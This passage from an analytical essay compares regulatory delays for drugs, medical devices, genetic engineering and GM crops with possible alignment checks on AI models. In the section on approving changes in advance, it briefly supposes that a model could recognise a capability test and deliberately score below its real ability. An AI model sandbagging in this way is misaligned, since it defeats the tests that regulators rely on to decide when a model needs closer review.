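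A safety check might have a similar effect in a takeoff if AI lowered the cost of research but not the cost of checking. However, drug companies would run some of their trials even if no law required them.

Regulation could also have added to the rising cost without any new law. Danzon and Keuffel note that the FDA may have raised its demands in ways nobody documented. Even a constant standard of proof can become more expensive to meet as medicine improves. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the difference in results that it has to detect. If an existing treatment provides half the benefit of the new one, a trial comparing the two has to detect a difference half as large as a placebo trial would, so it needs about four times as many patients. European regulators often ask for a comparison with an existing treatment, while the FDA more often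 accepts a comparison with a placebo.

Grabowski and colleagues attribute more than a third of the increase in cost per drug during the 1960s to the 1962 law. Danzon and Keuffel consider regulation's share of the later increase uncertain. That share would probably be hard to measure well without another sudden change in the law to study.

### How far Covid-19 vaccines compressed the check

The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly companies can get through drug trials when governments badly want the product. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer in March. Moderna began its large trial in late July, as did Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December. The process took eleven months, whereas a new vaccine commonly takes around ten years.

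Years of earlier research on related viruses and on the technology behind these vaccines helped. But much of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time that companies normally do one after another. Moderna ran animal studies alongside its first human trial. Pfizer combined the middle and final stages of testing into a single trial. Factories began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the companies sent data to regulators as it came in.

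Companies don't usually work this way because a failure at an early step would waste the money already spent on later ones. In 2020 governments took on much of that risk. The US government paid for much of Moderna's development and ordered 100 million doses before the results were in. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but it had a $1.95 billion US order that depended on the vaccine being authorised.

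Some waits remained. Pfizer's two doses had to be three weeks apart, and Moderna's four. The FDA also asked the companies to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their final dose. For Pfizer, these two waits took up nearly three of the four and a half months between the start of its large trial and the authorisation, while the FDA's decision took only three weeks.

The companies also had to wait for enough participants to catch the virus. Pfizer's main result rested on 170 cases among more than 40,000 participants. Cases accumulate faster when a disease is more common, so the severity of the pandemic made the trials faster. If 1% of an unvaccinated group of 20,000 people fall ill each month, a trial reaches 160 cases in less than a month, but at 0.1% it takes eight months.

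The regulator also accepted less evidence than usual at first. The December decision was an emergency authorisation, and the FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval only in August 2021, after a longer follow-up. Accepting less evidence to approve vaccines sooner seems to have been well worth it. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's approach to recent cases, finds that the faster approval had unprecedented net benefits.

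A government that badly wanted a new AI model could use most of the same methods. It could pay for the tests in advance, run them while developers were still training the model and allow limited use on provisional evidence. An alignment check would then take about as long as its slowest indispensable test. That test would not necessarily involve months of waiting, as the vaccine trials did, for immune responses to develop and infections to occur.

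### The estimate from drugs

The 1962 law delayed each new drug by between two and five years. The lower figure is roughly the extra time that drugs spent in FDA review by the late 1960s. The upper figure is nearly all of the growth in development time since the mid-1950s, and it overstates the law's effect because companies would have done some of the additional testing anyway.

The law also cut the yearly flow of new drugs by about half (plausibly between a third and 60%). The delay can't explain a lasting fall of that size, because most drugs don't depend on an earlier drug's approval. More likely, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing each drug, so the same research budget produced half as many.

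## Medical devices: what happened when the same product faced a lighter rule

The 1962 law applied to every new drug at once, which is why economists still argue about what would have happened without it. Medical devices allow better comparisons. The FDA regulates some devices much more strictly than others, and it occasionally moves one type of device to a lighter rule while the rules for similar types stay the same. Europe has also let companies sell some devices on less evidence than the United States requires.

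### Three classes and two routes

Since 1976, US law has divided devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers only have to register with the FDA. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as infusion pumps. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously harm them, such as pacemakers. Markedly new devices also go into Class III by default because nobody knows their risks yet. Since 1997, companies have been able to ask for a lower class for these new devices.

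A Class II device usually reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which may take only laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval. The company then has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

The standard cost estimates come from a 2010 industry survey of 204 companies, most of them young. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports that, on average, clearance cost $24 million and delayed sales by ten months. Getting a Class III device from concept to approval cost an average of $94 million, of which about $75 million was spent on meeting the FDA's requirements. Companies have a reason to give high figures in a survey about their regulator, and these companies would have done some of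 the testing even without the FDA's requirements.

The evidence on how long the trials take is better. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) covers 27 devices that addressed an unmet medical need and were approved between 2006 and 2013. Their main trials had a median length of three years and ranged from three months to about seven years.

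### What happened when the FDA eased the rules

Rogers studies 12 types of device, including daily-wear contact lenses and artificial blood vessels, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. The study leaves out moves that companies had petitioned for. Patenting rose more than twice as much after those moves, probably because companies petition when they expect to benefit.

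Rogers uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in devices whose rules stayed the same from the change in reclassified devices over the same years. If patents on daily-wear lenses rose by 15 a year and patents on extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III, rose by 5, the estimated effect would be 10 a year. The three comparison groups are devices with similar earlier levels of patenting and submissions, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later.

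The comparison would be misleading if the FDA had eased the rules just as a technology was taking off. That seems unlikely, because the timing depended mostly on bureaucracy. The FDA took ten years to announce the change for contact lenses, partly because much of the evidence was in manufacturers' confidential files. In the decade before the change, patenting also followed the same trend for the reclassified devices as for the matched ones.

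After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140% and submissions of new devices by about 315%, compared with matched devices. Comparisons with the other two groups show increases of roughly 280% to 340%. The starting numbers were small, since a typical device type had about eight patents and one submission a year before the move, and gained about 12 patents and three submissions a year. The newer patents also received two to three times as many citations, so companies weren't just patenting trivial changes.

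Rogers also studies reclassification from Class II to Class I, which removes the need for clearance. This change had a smaller effect on patenting, and the increase relative to matched devices could easily be due to chance.

| Change compared with similar devices | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | up 141% | up 63%, not statistically significant |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | up 316% | no data, as most need no submission |
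| New firms filing patents | up 164% | up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | no clear change | down about 30% |
| Reported hospitalisations | up by about three a year per device type | down 61–71% |

Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rule took effect. Some of the devices already existed, but companies had held them back or sold them only in Europe, so the strict rule had merely delayed those devices. Patenting rose gradually and stayed high, as you'd expect if companies had started new research. So the strict rule seems to have lowered the rate of progress as well as delaying individual products.

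If patenting rises from 8 to 20 a year when a strict rule becomes a moderate one, the strict rule had been cutting it by about 60%. This is close to the estimate for drugs, where the efficacy requirement cut the flow of new medicines by about half. But the figure for devices is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 reclassifications. Given the standard error, the 140% increase could be anywhere from about 20% to 260%, which corresponds to a cut of between a sixth and about 70%.

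The cut to innovation as a whole could also be smaller, because some of the money and talent that went into the reclassified devices may have come from less closely related work. Rogers finds no sign that inventors abandoned similar devices to work on the reclassified ones. Developers would have fewer places to move under a rule that covered all leading AI models than under a rule on one type of contact lens.

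### Which companies responded

The new activity came disproportionately from newcomers. The number of firms making their first submission to the FDA rose by 600%, although from a low base of about one firm per device type every 14 years. Rogers also divides firms into four groups by their experience with FDA reviews. Submissions rose by about 850% in the least experienced group and about 50% in the most experienced.

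This difference matters a lot for a takeoff because a few very rich companies build the most capable AI models. They can afford lawyers, tests and a few months without revenue from a new product. If they responded like the most experienced device makers, a strict rule would cut their output by about a third rather than 60%. But being rich isn't the same as having experience with a regulator, and no AI company has that experience because the regulator doesn't exist yet.

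### What happened to safety

Rogers finds no consistent change in serious harm across the three comparison groups when devices moved from Class III to Class II, but I am not very reassured by this.

The preferred comparison, with matched devices, shows about three more hospitalisations a year per device type, from a base of one every four years. Some of the increase may reflect more people using the devices, but Rogers had too little data on Class III device use to correct for that.

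More surprisingly, harm fell when devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes this to legal liability. At the time, FDA clearance gave companies substantial protection from lawsuits, and they lost it when their devices no longer needed clearance. Safety improved most at large firms, which have more to lose in court than small firms that can go bankrupt. When the FDA eased the rules in 2015 for devices that had no such protection to lose, safety didn't change.

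The results also depend on how long a type of device has existed. Rogers estimates that moving a device out of Class III makes serious events a larger share of reported problems if the technology is less than about 30 years old, and a smaller share if it is older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the cutoff is about 63 years. These ages come from fitting a straight line through scattered results, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the pattern makes sense, because engineers learn over time how a device fails and can write standards to prevent it.

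Rogers states that all these devices were established types, so the estimates describe improvements to existing technologies, not the appearance of radically new ones. The FDA also chose devices that it thought could safely face a lighter rule. The study measures the effect of relaxing a requirement, whereas an AI rule would introduce one.

Evidence on the effects of stricter device rules is weaker. The European Union has tightened its requirements in recent years. According to a 2026 review, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduced innovation was until recently based mostly on companies' own reports.

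### Why the first device waits longest

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, finds that the first high-risk device of its kind spends 34% longer, or 7.2 months more, in the FDA approval process than the devices that follow it. Among drugs, by contrast, the first to apply has a slight advantage.

Stern used heart devices to test whether the delay arises because regulators need time to understand a new technology. This was possible because the FDA sometimes puts a familiar technology into a new administrative category. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, but from 1997 it gave some later designs new category codes, including one for designs with two electrodes in the heart. An earlier version of the study, in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014),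 finds that the first device in a new category waited five to seven months longer, even after allowing for whether the FDA already knew the technology. Technological novelty itself added no clear delay, but the study had only eight groups of devices and could easily have missed a delay of several months.

Stern thinks the main problem is that neither companies nor the FDA know what a good application looks like. When the FDA publishes guidelines for a type of device, companies know which tests to run and reviewers know how to judge the results. Four such documents covered nine types of heart device, and approval times for those types fell by about six months, or 41%, compared with similar devices that had no guidelines. But only 15 devices in the sample came after the guidelines, and the FDA may have written guidelines for devices it was already getting quicker at reviewing.

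Published standards could therefore make AI checks much faster, but someone first has to learn enough to write them. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent in 2002 and published its guidelines in 2008, by which time it had approved four such stents. AI developers release several generations of models in six years, and would presumably release more during a takeoff. Standards based on experience with earlier models could be out of date by the time they were published. Carpenter and Ezell's worry that nobody has established indicators of catastrophic AI risk is partly about this problem.

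The delay may also affect which firms go first. Stern estimates that the delay costs a pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Small independent firms make up 7–17% of pioneers, depending on the definition, and 14–23% of followers. Stern could observe only approved devices, so these shares exclude pioneers that gave up.

### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

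Grennan and Town compare the same product, stents, under European and US rules from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, a company could sell a stent after showing that it was safe and performed as intended. To sell it in the United States, the company also had to show that the stent was effective, which usually meant running a large randomised trial.

European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached the United States arrived an average of ten months later than in Europe, or 17 months later for the newer drug-coated stents. Four-fifths of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States. But those stents accounted for only 23% of European use, so counting products greatly exaggerates what American patients missed.

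Doctors learned a lot more from the additional trials. By the time a stent entered the American market, companies had typically tested it on 1,313 patients over 28 months, compared with 280 patients over 19 months for Europe. The usual follow-up period was 12 months in both, and most of the additional time went on recruiting more patients. Grennan and Town put the cost of trials at $1.6 million a month, a figure from the same industry survey as the cost of premarket approval.

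To find out whether the information was useful, Grennan and Town looked at what European doctors did while the American trials were under way. Doctors' use of the stents in those trials varied less from month to month and rose on average. Neither change happened with stents not in American trials. They conclude that doctors learned from the trials but learned almost nothing from using the stents, partly because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes.

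That is a problem for Gans's argument that faster adoption of AI helps regulators discover harms. Millions of people can use a product without anyone learning much about its faults if nobody collects the results. AI companies at least have records of how people use their models, though these may not show whether a model is hiding something.

Grennan and Town then weigh better information against later access and higher costs, and estimate that the best policy would require 16 to 17 months of trials beyond what Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this, while Europe could have increased total benefits to patients and companies by 3–6% by testing more. But Europe could also use information from American trials, and accounting for this reduces the best amount of additional testing for Europe to between six and 13 months.

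The best trial length varies a lot with the assumptions. If each month of trials cost twice as much, and companies dropped stents that could no longer cover their costs, it would fall to 7–9 months. If new stents varied half as much in quality, little or no additional testing would be worthwhile. If a month of trials provided five times as much information, the best length would fall to 9–12 months. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, there would be no reason to require additional trials before sale.

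Strict approval could be about right for stents even though Rogers finds that it suppresses a lot of innovation, because the two studies measure different losses. Grennan and Town study how long to test stents that companies had already invented. They don't estimate how many more stents companies would have invented under a lighter rule, and they warn against carelessly applying their numbers to other products.

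The average quality of new stents also barely changed between 2004 and 2013, and patients gained mostly from having more designs to choose from. Patients lose little by waiting ten months for a stent that is about as good as the last one. During a takeoff, models released ten months apart could differ greatly in ability, so a delay of that length would forgo more of the benefits and also postpone more of the danger.

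### Approving changes in advance

The maker of an AI-based device may want to retrain it every few months after approval, whereas a stent stays the same. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a company ordinarily needs a new submission for each significant change to its device. If each submission took ten months, the software would be out of date most of the time.

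The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which a company submits with its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. Devices on either of the two main routes are eligible.

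Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, and expects to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan could specify what data the company will use for retraining, which test each retrained version must pass and how accurate that version must be. The FDA checks this procedure once. Testing each version still takes time, but the company no longer has to wait for the FDA to review it.

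This removes the regulator's part of the wait, *w*, in the earlier formula for dependent generations. A similar plan for AI models could let a developer make routine improvements at nearly full speed, while larger changes would need a new review. The plan would make a safety rule less burdensome, but if most progress came from changes the plan allowed, the rule would also be much less effective at slowing a takeoff.

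The approach only works when the company can describe the change beforehand and has a test that would catch a bad result. Tumour software does one task, and doctors can find out whether it was right. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what the next version will be able to do until after training. A regulator could set limits in the plan, such as requiring a full review if a model passed a certain score on a test of hacking or AI research. Such a limit would be only as reliable as the test, and a model that could recognise the test might deliberately score below its real ability.

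### Whether a new AI model is more like a mature device

An AI developer could reasonably argue for the quicker route, because a new model often has much the same design as the last one and the company can run the same tests on both. If a longer wait wasn't justified for the first two-electrode defibrillator than for an ordinary one, it may not be justified for a slightly better chatbot either.

But substantial equivalence is a judgment about risk as well as design, and two models with nearly identical designs can differ greatly in how much harm they could do if they misbehaved. The time horizons of leading models grew about tenfold in little more than a year. AI developers also have far less than 30 years of experience with how these systems fail, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago.

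Comparing each model with the one before could also hide a large cumulative change. If regulators examined one model and each later model were 50% more capable than its predecessor, its sixth successor would be more than 11 times as capable as the model they first examined. Medical devices already have a version of this problem. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine judged that 510(k) clearance was not enough to assure safety.

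The mature device is a fair comparison for minor updates, and a plan approved in advance would probably be enough for them. A model that can take over a new part of AI research is closer to a first-of-its-kind device. Such models would drive a takeoff, and the device evidence suggests that their wait would be longer than the averages. Rogers finds that leaving Class III increased patenting most for the youngest technologies, whose safety was also most likely to get worse.

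## Genetic engineering: a pause on research and a barrier to sale

The FDA leaves most laboratory research alone and intervenes only when a company wants to test a product on people or sell it. In the 1970s, biologists restricted genetic engineering at the research stage because they feared a laboratory accident could start an epidemic. Two decades later, European governments held up the sale of genetically modified (GM) crops but left research on them legal.

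### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put such DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it each time it divided. Paul Berg had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, but held off when colleagues objected. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a strain carrying tumour-virus genes escaped.

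In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists asked only that researchers think carefully before experimenting with ordinary animal DNA, so much of the field could carry on.

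The letter had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that everyone complied. This was easier than it sounds because few laboratories had the necessary skills, and several of the people who ran them had signed the letter. Most of these laboratories also depended on public funding, and nobody would lose sales by waiting because there was no market yet.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, while a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The general pause had lasted seven months.

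### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful working practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses.

They also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The standard laboratory strain met EK1. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals or people.

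The precautions became stricter as the source of the DNA got closer to humans. Copying random pieces of mouse DNA required P3 and EK2. Doing the same with human DNA required either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. The NIH prohibited some experiments, such as copying the genes for powerful toxins or releasing engineered organisms into the environment.

Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it. Private companies did not have to, although the NIH asked them to comply. Some local politicians wanted stricter limits. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city.

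Some experiments had to wait much longer than seven months. Scientists at Asilomar expected someone to breed a suitably weak strain of *E. coli* soon, but Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama needed more than a year, and the NIH did not certify the strain until the end of 1976. Nobody had yet produced an EK3 strain, and hardly any P4 laboratories were available. Researchers who followed the recommendations therefore waited nearly two years after Asilomar to copy random mouse DNA, and longer to copy human DNA.

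Nobody seems to have measured how much research these rules prevented, as Peltzman and others tried to do for drugs. The technique was so new that there was no earlier trend to compare with. The evidence that work moved abroad is anecdotal. The best-known case is Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which in 1978 took its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site.

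Genentech, a small Californian company, avoided the strictest requirements by assembling an insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying one from human cells. According to *Global regulatory policies for animal biotechnology*, Genentech created its insulin in 1978 and the FDA approved it in 1982.

Researchers went from a worldwide pause to working insulin in four years, which suggests that the restrictions did little lasting harm to the field as a whole. The NIH began moving to relax them in 1977. They probably delayed the field by months, and particular lines of work by two years or more. The length of the delay depended largely on whether researchers could reach the same goal through an experiment that the rules treated as safer.

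### How long crop approvals take

To sell a new GM crop in the United States, a developer first asks the Department of Agriculture for permission to grow it in field trials. After the trials, the developer petitions the department to stop regulating the crop. *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States*, by Smart, Blum and Wesseler, measures how long each step took. The full results are in Smart (2022), *Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops*.

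| When the developer first applied | Field trials | Decision on the petition | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 1,110 days | 210 days | 1,321 days |
| 1998–2015 | 1,614 days | 889 days | 2,467 days |

The average approval time rose from about three and a half years to almost seven. Developers would run many of the field trials anyway, to check that the new gene is stable and that the crop grows well, so the wait for a decision on the petition is a better measure of how long the government takes. That wait more than quadrupled, from seven months to nearly two and a half years.

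No new US law explains the change. The only relevant procedural reform that Smart describes came in 2012, and the department meant it to speed up approvals. But the slowdown coincided with several public controversies over GM crops, including one about whether they harmed monarch butterflies. An internal department inquiry also blamed competing demands on its staff. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem if new models arrived faster than it could hire people to examine them.

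Approvals became quicker at first, as would be expected when regulators gain experience. Until 1997, each year's new applications took about 108 days less than the previous year's. From 1998 the improvement was only about five days a year. The later averages may be too low, because they leave out crops still in field trials when the study ended and crops that developers had abandoned.

Approval in the European Union (EU) took an average of 1,763 days. A developer applies through one member state, which took an average of 263 days to pass the application on. The scientific risk assessment took another 929 days. After the assessment, representatives of the member states vote, and if they can't reach a large enough majority either way, the European Commission can decide. This political step took 594 days, about a third of the total.

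Comparing the American and European totals would be misleading, because almost all the European applications were to import a crop, not grow it, and so didn't need new field trials in Europe. Smart instead compares the scientific review of the same 26 crops, which took 686 days in the United States and 995 in the EU, even though American regulators had approved every crop first.

The usual estimate of the cost comes from an industry survey, in which developers reported spending an average of $136 million on each new crop trait they introduced between 2008 and 2012, including $35 million on regulatory requirements. The survey also put the time from discovery to sale at about 13 years. The companies that supplied the figures want lighter rules, and their trade association, CropLife International, commissioned the survey. An earlier academic estimate, which Smart also cites, put the cost of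 compliance for two common types of GM maize at $6 million to $15 million.

Even by the industry's figures, regulation made up only about a quarter of the cost. But a fixed cost of $35 million matters much more for a minor crop than for a major one. If a new lettuce brought in $5 million a year after other expenses, covering the cost of approval would take seven years. Maize, soybeans and cotton made up about two-thirds of the American applications. As with cancer trials, the requirement probably affected what companies worked on as well as how much work they did.

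### The EU halt and its effect on research

The EU approved no new GM crops for sale between October 1998 and 2004, although it never passed a law to stop approvals. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients.

Researchers could still apply to run field trials, so the number of trials gives some idea of how a barrier to sale affects research. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) found that notifications of new trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. The United States had no comparable decline. By the end of 2001 the halt had lasted only a little over three years, and everyone knew it might end, but it still appears to have led companies and universities to give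 up most of their field trials.

The halt probably did not cause the entire fall, because European shoppers were turning against GM food at the same time. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes how Marks & Spencer's ban on GM ingredients in March 1999 led other British supermarkets to follow. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% of developers in a European Commission survey gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling GM research. Others cited public opposition or doubted that anyone would buy the crops. The researchers still concluded that the unclear legal situation was the main cause.

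According to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology contribute to biotech*, the Commission's researchers found that large companies had moved research and field trials outside the EU, while small ones had dropped out. The German company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move its plant science division to the United States. Policy Options' *Is Canada's agricultural regulatory system competitive* (2017), an opinion article critical of heavy regulation, attributes the move partly to the 13 years BASF had spent getting a potato approved in Europe.

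Regulation doesn't always drive work abroad, though. *Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada* describes a survey of Canadian plant breeders in which only 9% said they had sent plant material to partners abroad to get it to market sooner. Many breeders found Canada's rules a nuisance, but the rules didn't close the market as the EU's had.

A second test came in 2018, when the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules also covered crops made with newer gene-editing methods. EU lawmakers have since moved to soften that position. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* reports a survey by the seed industry's own association, which found that about 40% of small and medium-sized companies and 33% of large ones stopped or reduced their work with these methods after the ruling. Public opinion is a less likely explanation for these cutbacks,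 because the legal change came from judges and at a known date.

The ruling reduced research aimed at products that companies could no longer easily sell, but it had little effect on their use of gene editing to find out what particular genes do. That work doesn't result in a GM product, so the ruling didn't restrict it. A breeder can edit a plant in the laboratory, learn which gene makes it resist a disease, and then use that knowledge in conventional breeding.

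### Why few GM crops were better for consumers

Most of the successful GM crops help farmers by resisting insects or surviving weedkiller. Companies had also hoped to sell products with benefits that shoppers would notice, such as fruit that ripened more slowly and healthier oils. UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations* describes a 2009 study in which the economist Gregory Graff and colleagues traced the history of 558 such innovations. The number of innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined, when it should have been growing as the technology matured.

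Graff's team thinks the EU halt is the most likely cause, because it began in the same year and influenced regulators in other countries. A halt in Europe could also affect American developers that hoped to export their crops. But many things went wrong for GM crops between 1998 and 2000, so the close match in timing is only weak evidence for any one cause. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, paid for part of the team's study.

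Consumer rejection, the obvious alternative explanation, can't easily account for the early failures, because shoppers initially liked some of these products. *Market introduction of plant varieties and products with gene-edited traits* describes a GM tomato paste that sold successfully in Britain from 1996 to 1999, labelled as GM and priced 20% below its competitors. The slow-ripening Flavr Savr tomato also sold well at first in California. Its developer gave up on it in 1997 for business reasons, before the halt began.

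Consumer rejection better explains what happened later. The EU has approved more than 60 GM crops for import as food or animal feed, but *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that almost no food labelled as GM reaches the shelves in most EU countries. If approval had been the main obstacle, shops should have sold more GM food once approvals resumed.

The products may also have been hard to make profitably. Lheureux and Menrad found that European field trials of traits meant to improve quality had been declining since 1995, three years before the halt, and that the same thing happened in the United States. Maize with a healthier oil is worth more only if everyone in the supply chain keeps it separate, which is expensive, whereas farmers can sell insect-resistant maize mixed with other maize.

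Public opinion and regulation also influenced each other. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues argue in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015) that Europe's strict rules reflected distrust of regulators and the strength of environmental groups. They add that GM seeds competed with pesticides, and that many large pesticide makers were European while most GM seed companies were American. European politicians had little reason to protect an unpopular foreign technology that might hurt an industry at home.

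The halt therefore probably sped up a decline that would have partly happened anyway. It explains the sudden drop in European field trials more convincingly than the worldwide shortage of better food. Genetically engineered medicines flourished even though they also had to pass a strict approval process. Patients wanted them, doctors trusted the regulators, and companies knew roughly what evidence they needed, whereas a GM crop could meet every scientific requirement and still be held up by a political vote.

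### Gene therapy after 1999

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died four days after receiving such a virus in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The virus had set off a massive immune reaction.

The trial stopped at once, and within weeks the FDA suspended two company trials that delivered similar viruses to the liver. In January 2000, after inspectors had found serious violations, the FDA suspended all the human trials at the university's gene therapy institute. The NIH then learned that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical problems in trials that used this type of virus. In March the two agencies announced closer monitoring of gene therapy trials across the country.

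Neither agency stopped gene therapy research in general. Researchers worldwide began roughly 115 gene therapy trials in 1999 and an average of about 100 a year over the next five years. But Europe didn't approve its first gene therapy until 2012, and the United States didn't approve one for an inherited disease until 2017, so a shortage of trials doesn't explain the long wait for useful treatments.

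The main problem was the science. In 1995, an NIH review concluded that no gene therapy trial had clearly shown a benefit to patients. A French trial later gave working immune systems to children born without them, but in 2002 two of the children developed leukaemia. The virus used to deliver the gene had inserted it next to one that can cause cancer. The FDA responded in January 2003 by suspending more than two dozen American trials that used similar viruses.

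Researchers needed viruses that provoked weaker immune reactions or inserted their genes more safely, and these took years to develop. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, ran one of the laboratories that found them. The roughly 500 trials that began between 2000 and 2004 led to hardly any approved treatments, though they should have led to several fairly soon if the rules had been the main obstacle.

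The suspensions set some research groups back by months or years, and Gelsinger's death scared away investors as well as alarming regulators. But the rules probably account for only a small part of the overall delay. They may even have saved time by directing researchers towards better monitoring and safer viruses, which were necessary for treatments that doctors would be willing to use.

### Which restriction resembles which AI check

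Of these precedents, the 1976 guidelines are the closest to a check on AI research. They applied before an experiment began, whether or not anyone planned to sell the result, and required more precautions when the estimated danger was greater. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to pass an alignment check before using a new model to build the next one.

The NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding, but that threat would have little effect on the companies that build the leading AI models. They are more like Genentech, which the guidelines didn't bind, than Harvard, which had to go to Porton Down to comply with them. Restricting AI companies' internal research would require a law and a way to monitor that research. The voluntary compliance of 1974 is also a poor guide, because those scientists gave up seven months of experiments, while AI companies could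 be giving up a lead worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Crop approval is more like a check on the release of AI products. The European field trials show that such a check can also discourage research, by making it less likely to pay off. A check on AI releases would affect research mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips and staff. But a GM seed earns its developer nothing until farmers can plant it, whereas a company can use an AI model internally before release. That internal use is more like European breeders' use of gene editing to study genes, which the barrier to sale hardly affected.

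A check on research could still last much longer than the people who impose it expect. The longest waits of the 1970s arose because the NIH required weakened bacteria that nobody had bred yet, not because officials were slow to read applications. If a law required AI developers to pass an alignment check that nobody yet knew how to design, they would have to wait until someone designed one or the government relaxed the requirement.

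## When competition loosened the rules, and when it did not

The NIH guidelines of 1976 kept many genetic engineering experiments out of ordinary laboratories. Five years later, American biologists could do most of the same experiments without asking the NIH. The rules on American nuclear power, by contrast, became stricter in the 1970s and stayed strict for decades. Safety requirements for AI could be loosened or stay strict, and the most obvious reason for a government to loosen them is fear of falling behind a rival.

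### Erosion and learning

A rule erodes when it becomes weaker because those bound by it fear losing to rival companies or countries. The written rule can change, or officials can simply apply it less strictly. When a government relaxes a rule because the risk proved smaller than it had feared, that is learning rather than erosion, and there is little reason to want the old rule back.

It is often hard to tell whether competition eroded a rule or regulators learned that the risk was smaller than they had thought. A company that fears its rivals will usually argue that the risk is small, and it may be right. But if a rule loosened before anyone had new evidence about the risk, learning can't be the reason. Learning also doesn't justify a change that goes beyond the evidence, such as relaxing the rules on all experiments when only one kind has been shown to be safe. Governments can also speed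 up a check without accepting more risk by hiring more people to do it, which is neither erosion nor learning.

### The DNA guidelines, 1976 to 1982

The original DNA guidelines lasted two and a half years. Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued them, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could start an epidemic. The guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, so the revision took two years of workshops, hearings and legal review.

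After that the rules loosened quickly. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | First full revision, with a procedure for making further changes |
| January 1980 | Weaker containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used |
| November 1980 | Weaker containment for more experiments, and less paperwork |
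| July 1981 | Experiments with K-12 and a few similar organisms exempt |
| April 1982 | Rules simplified, but still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

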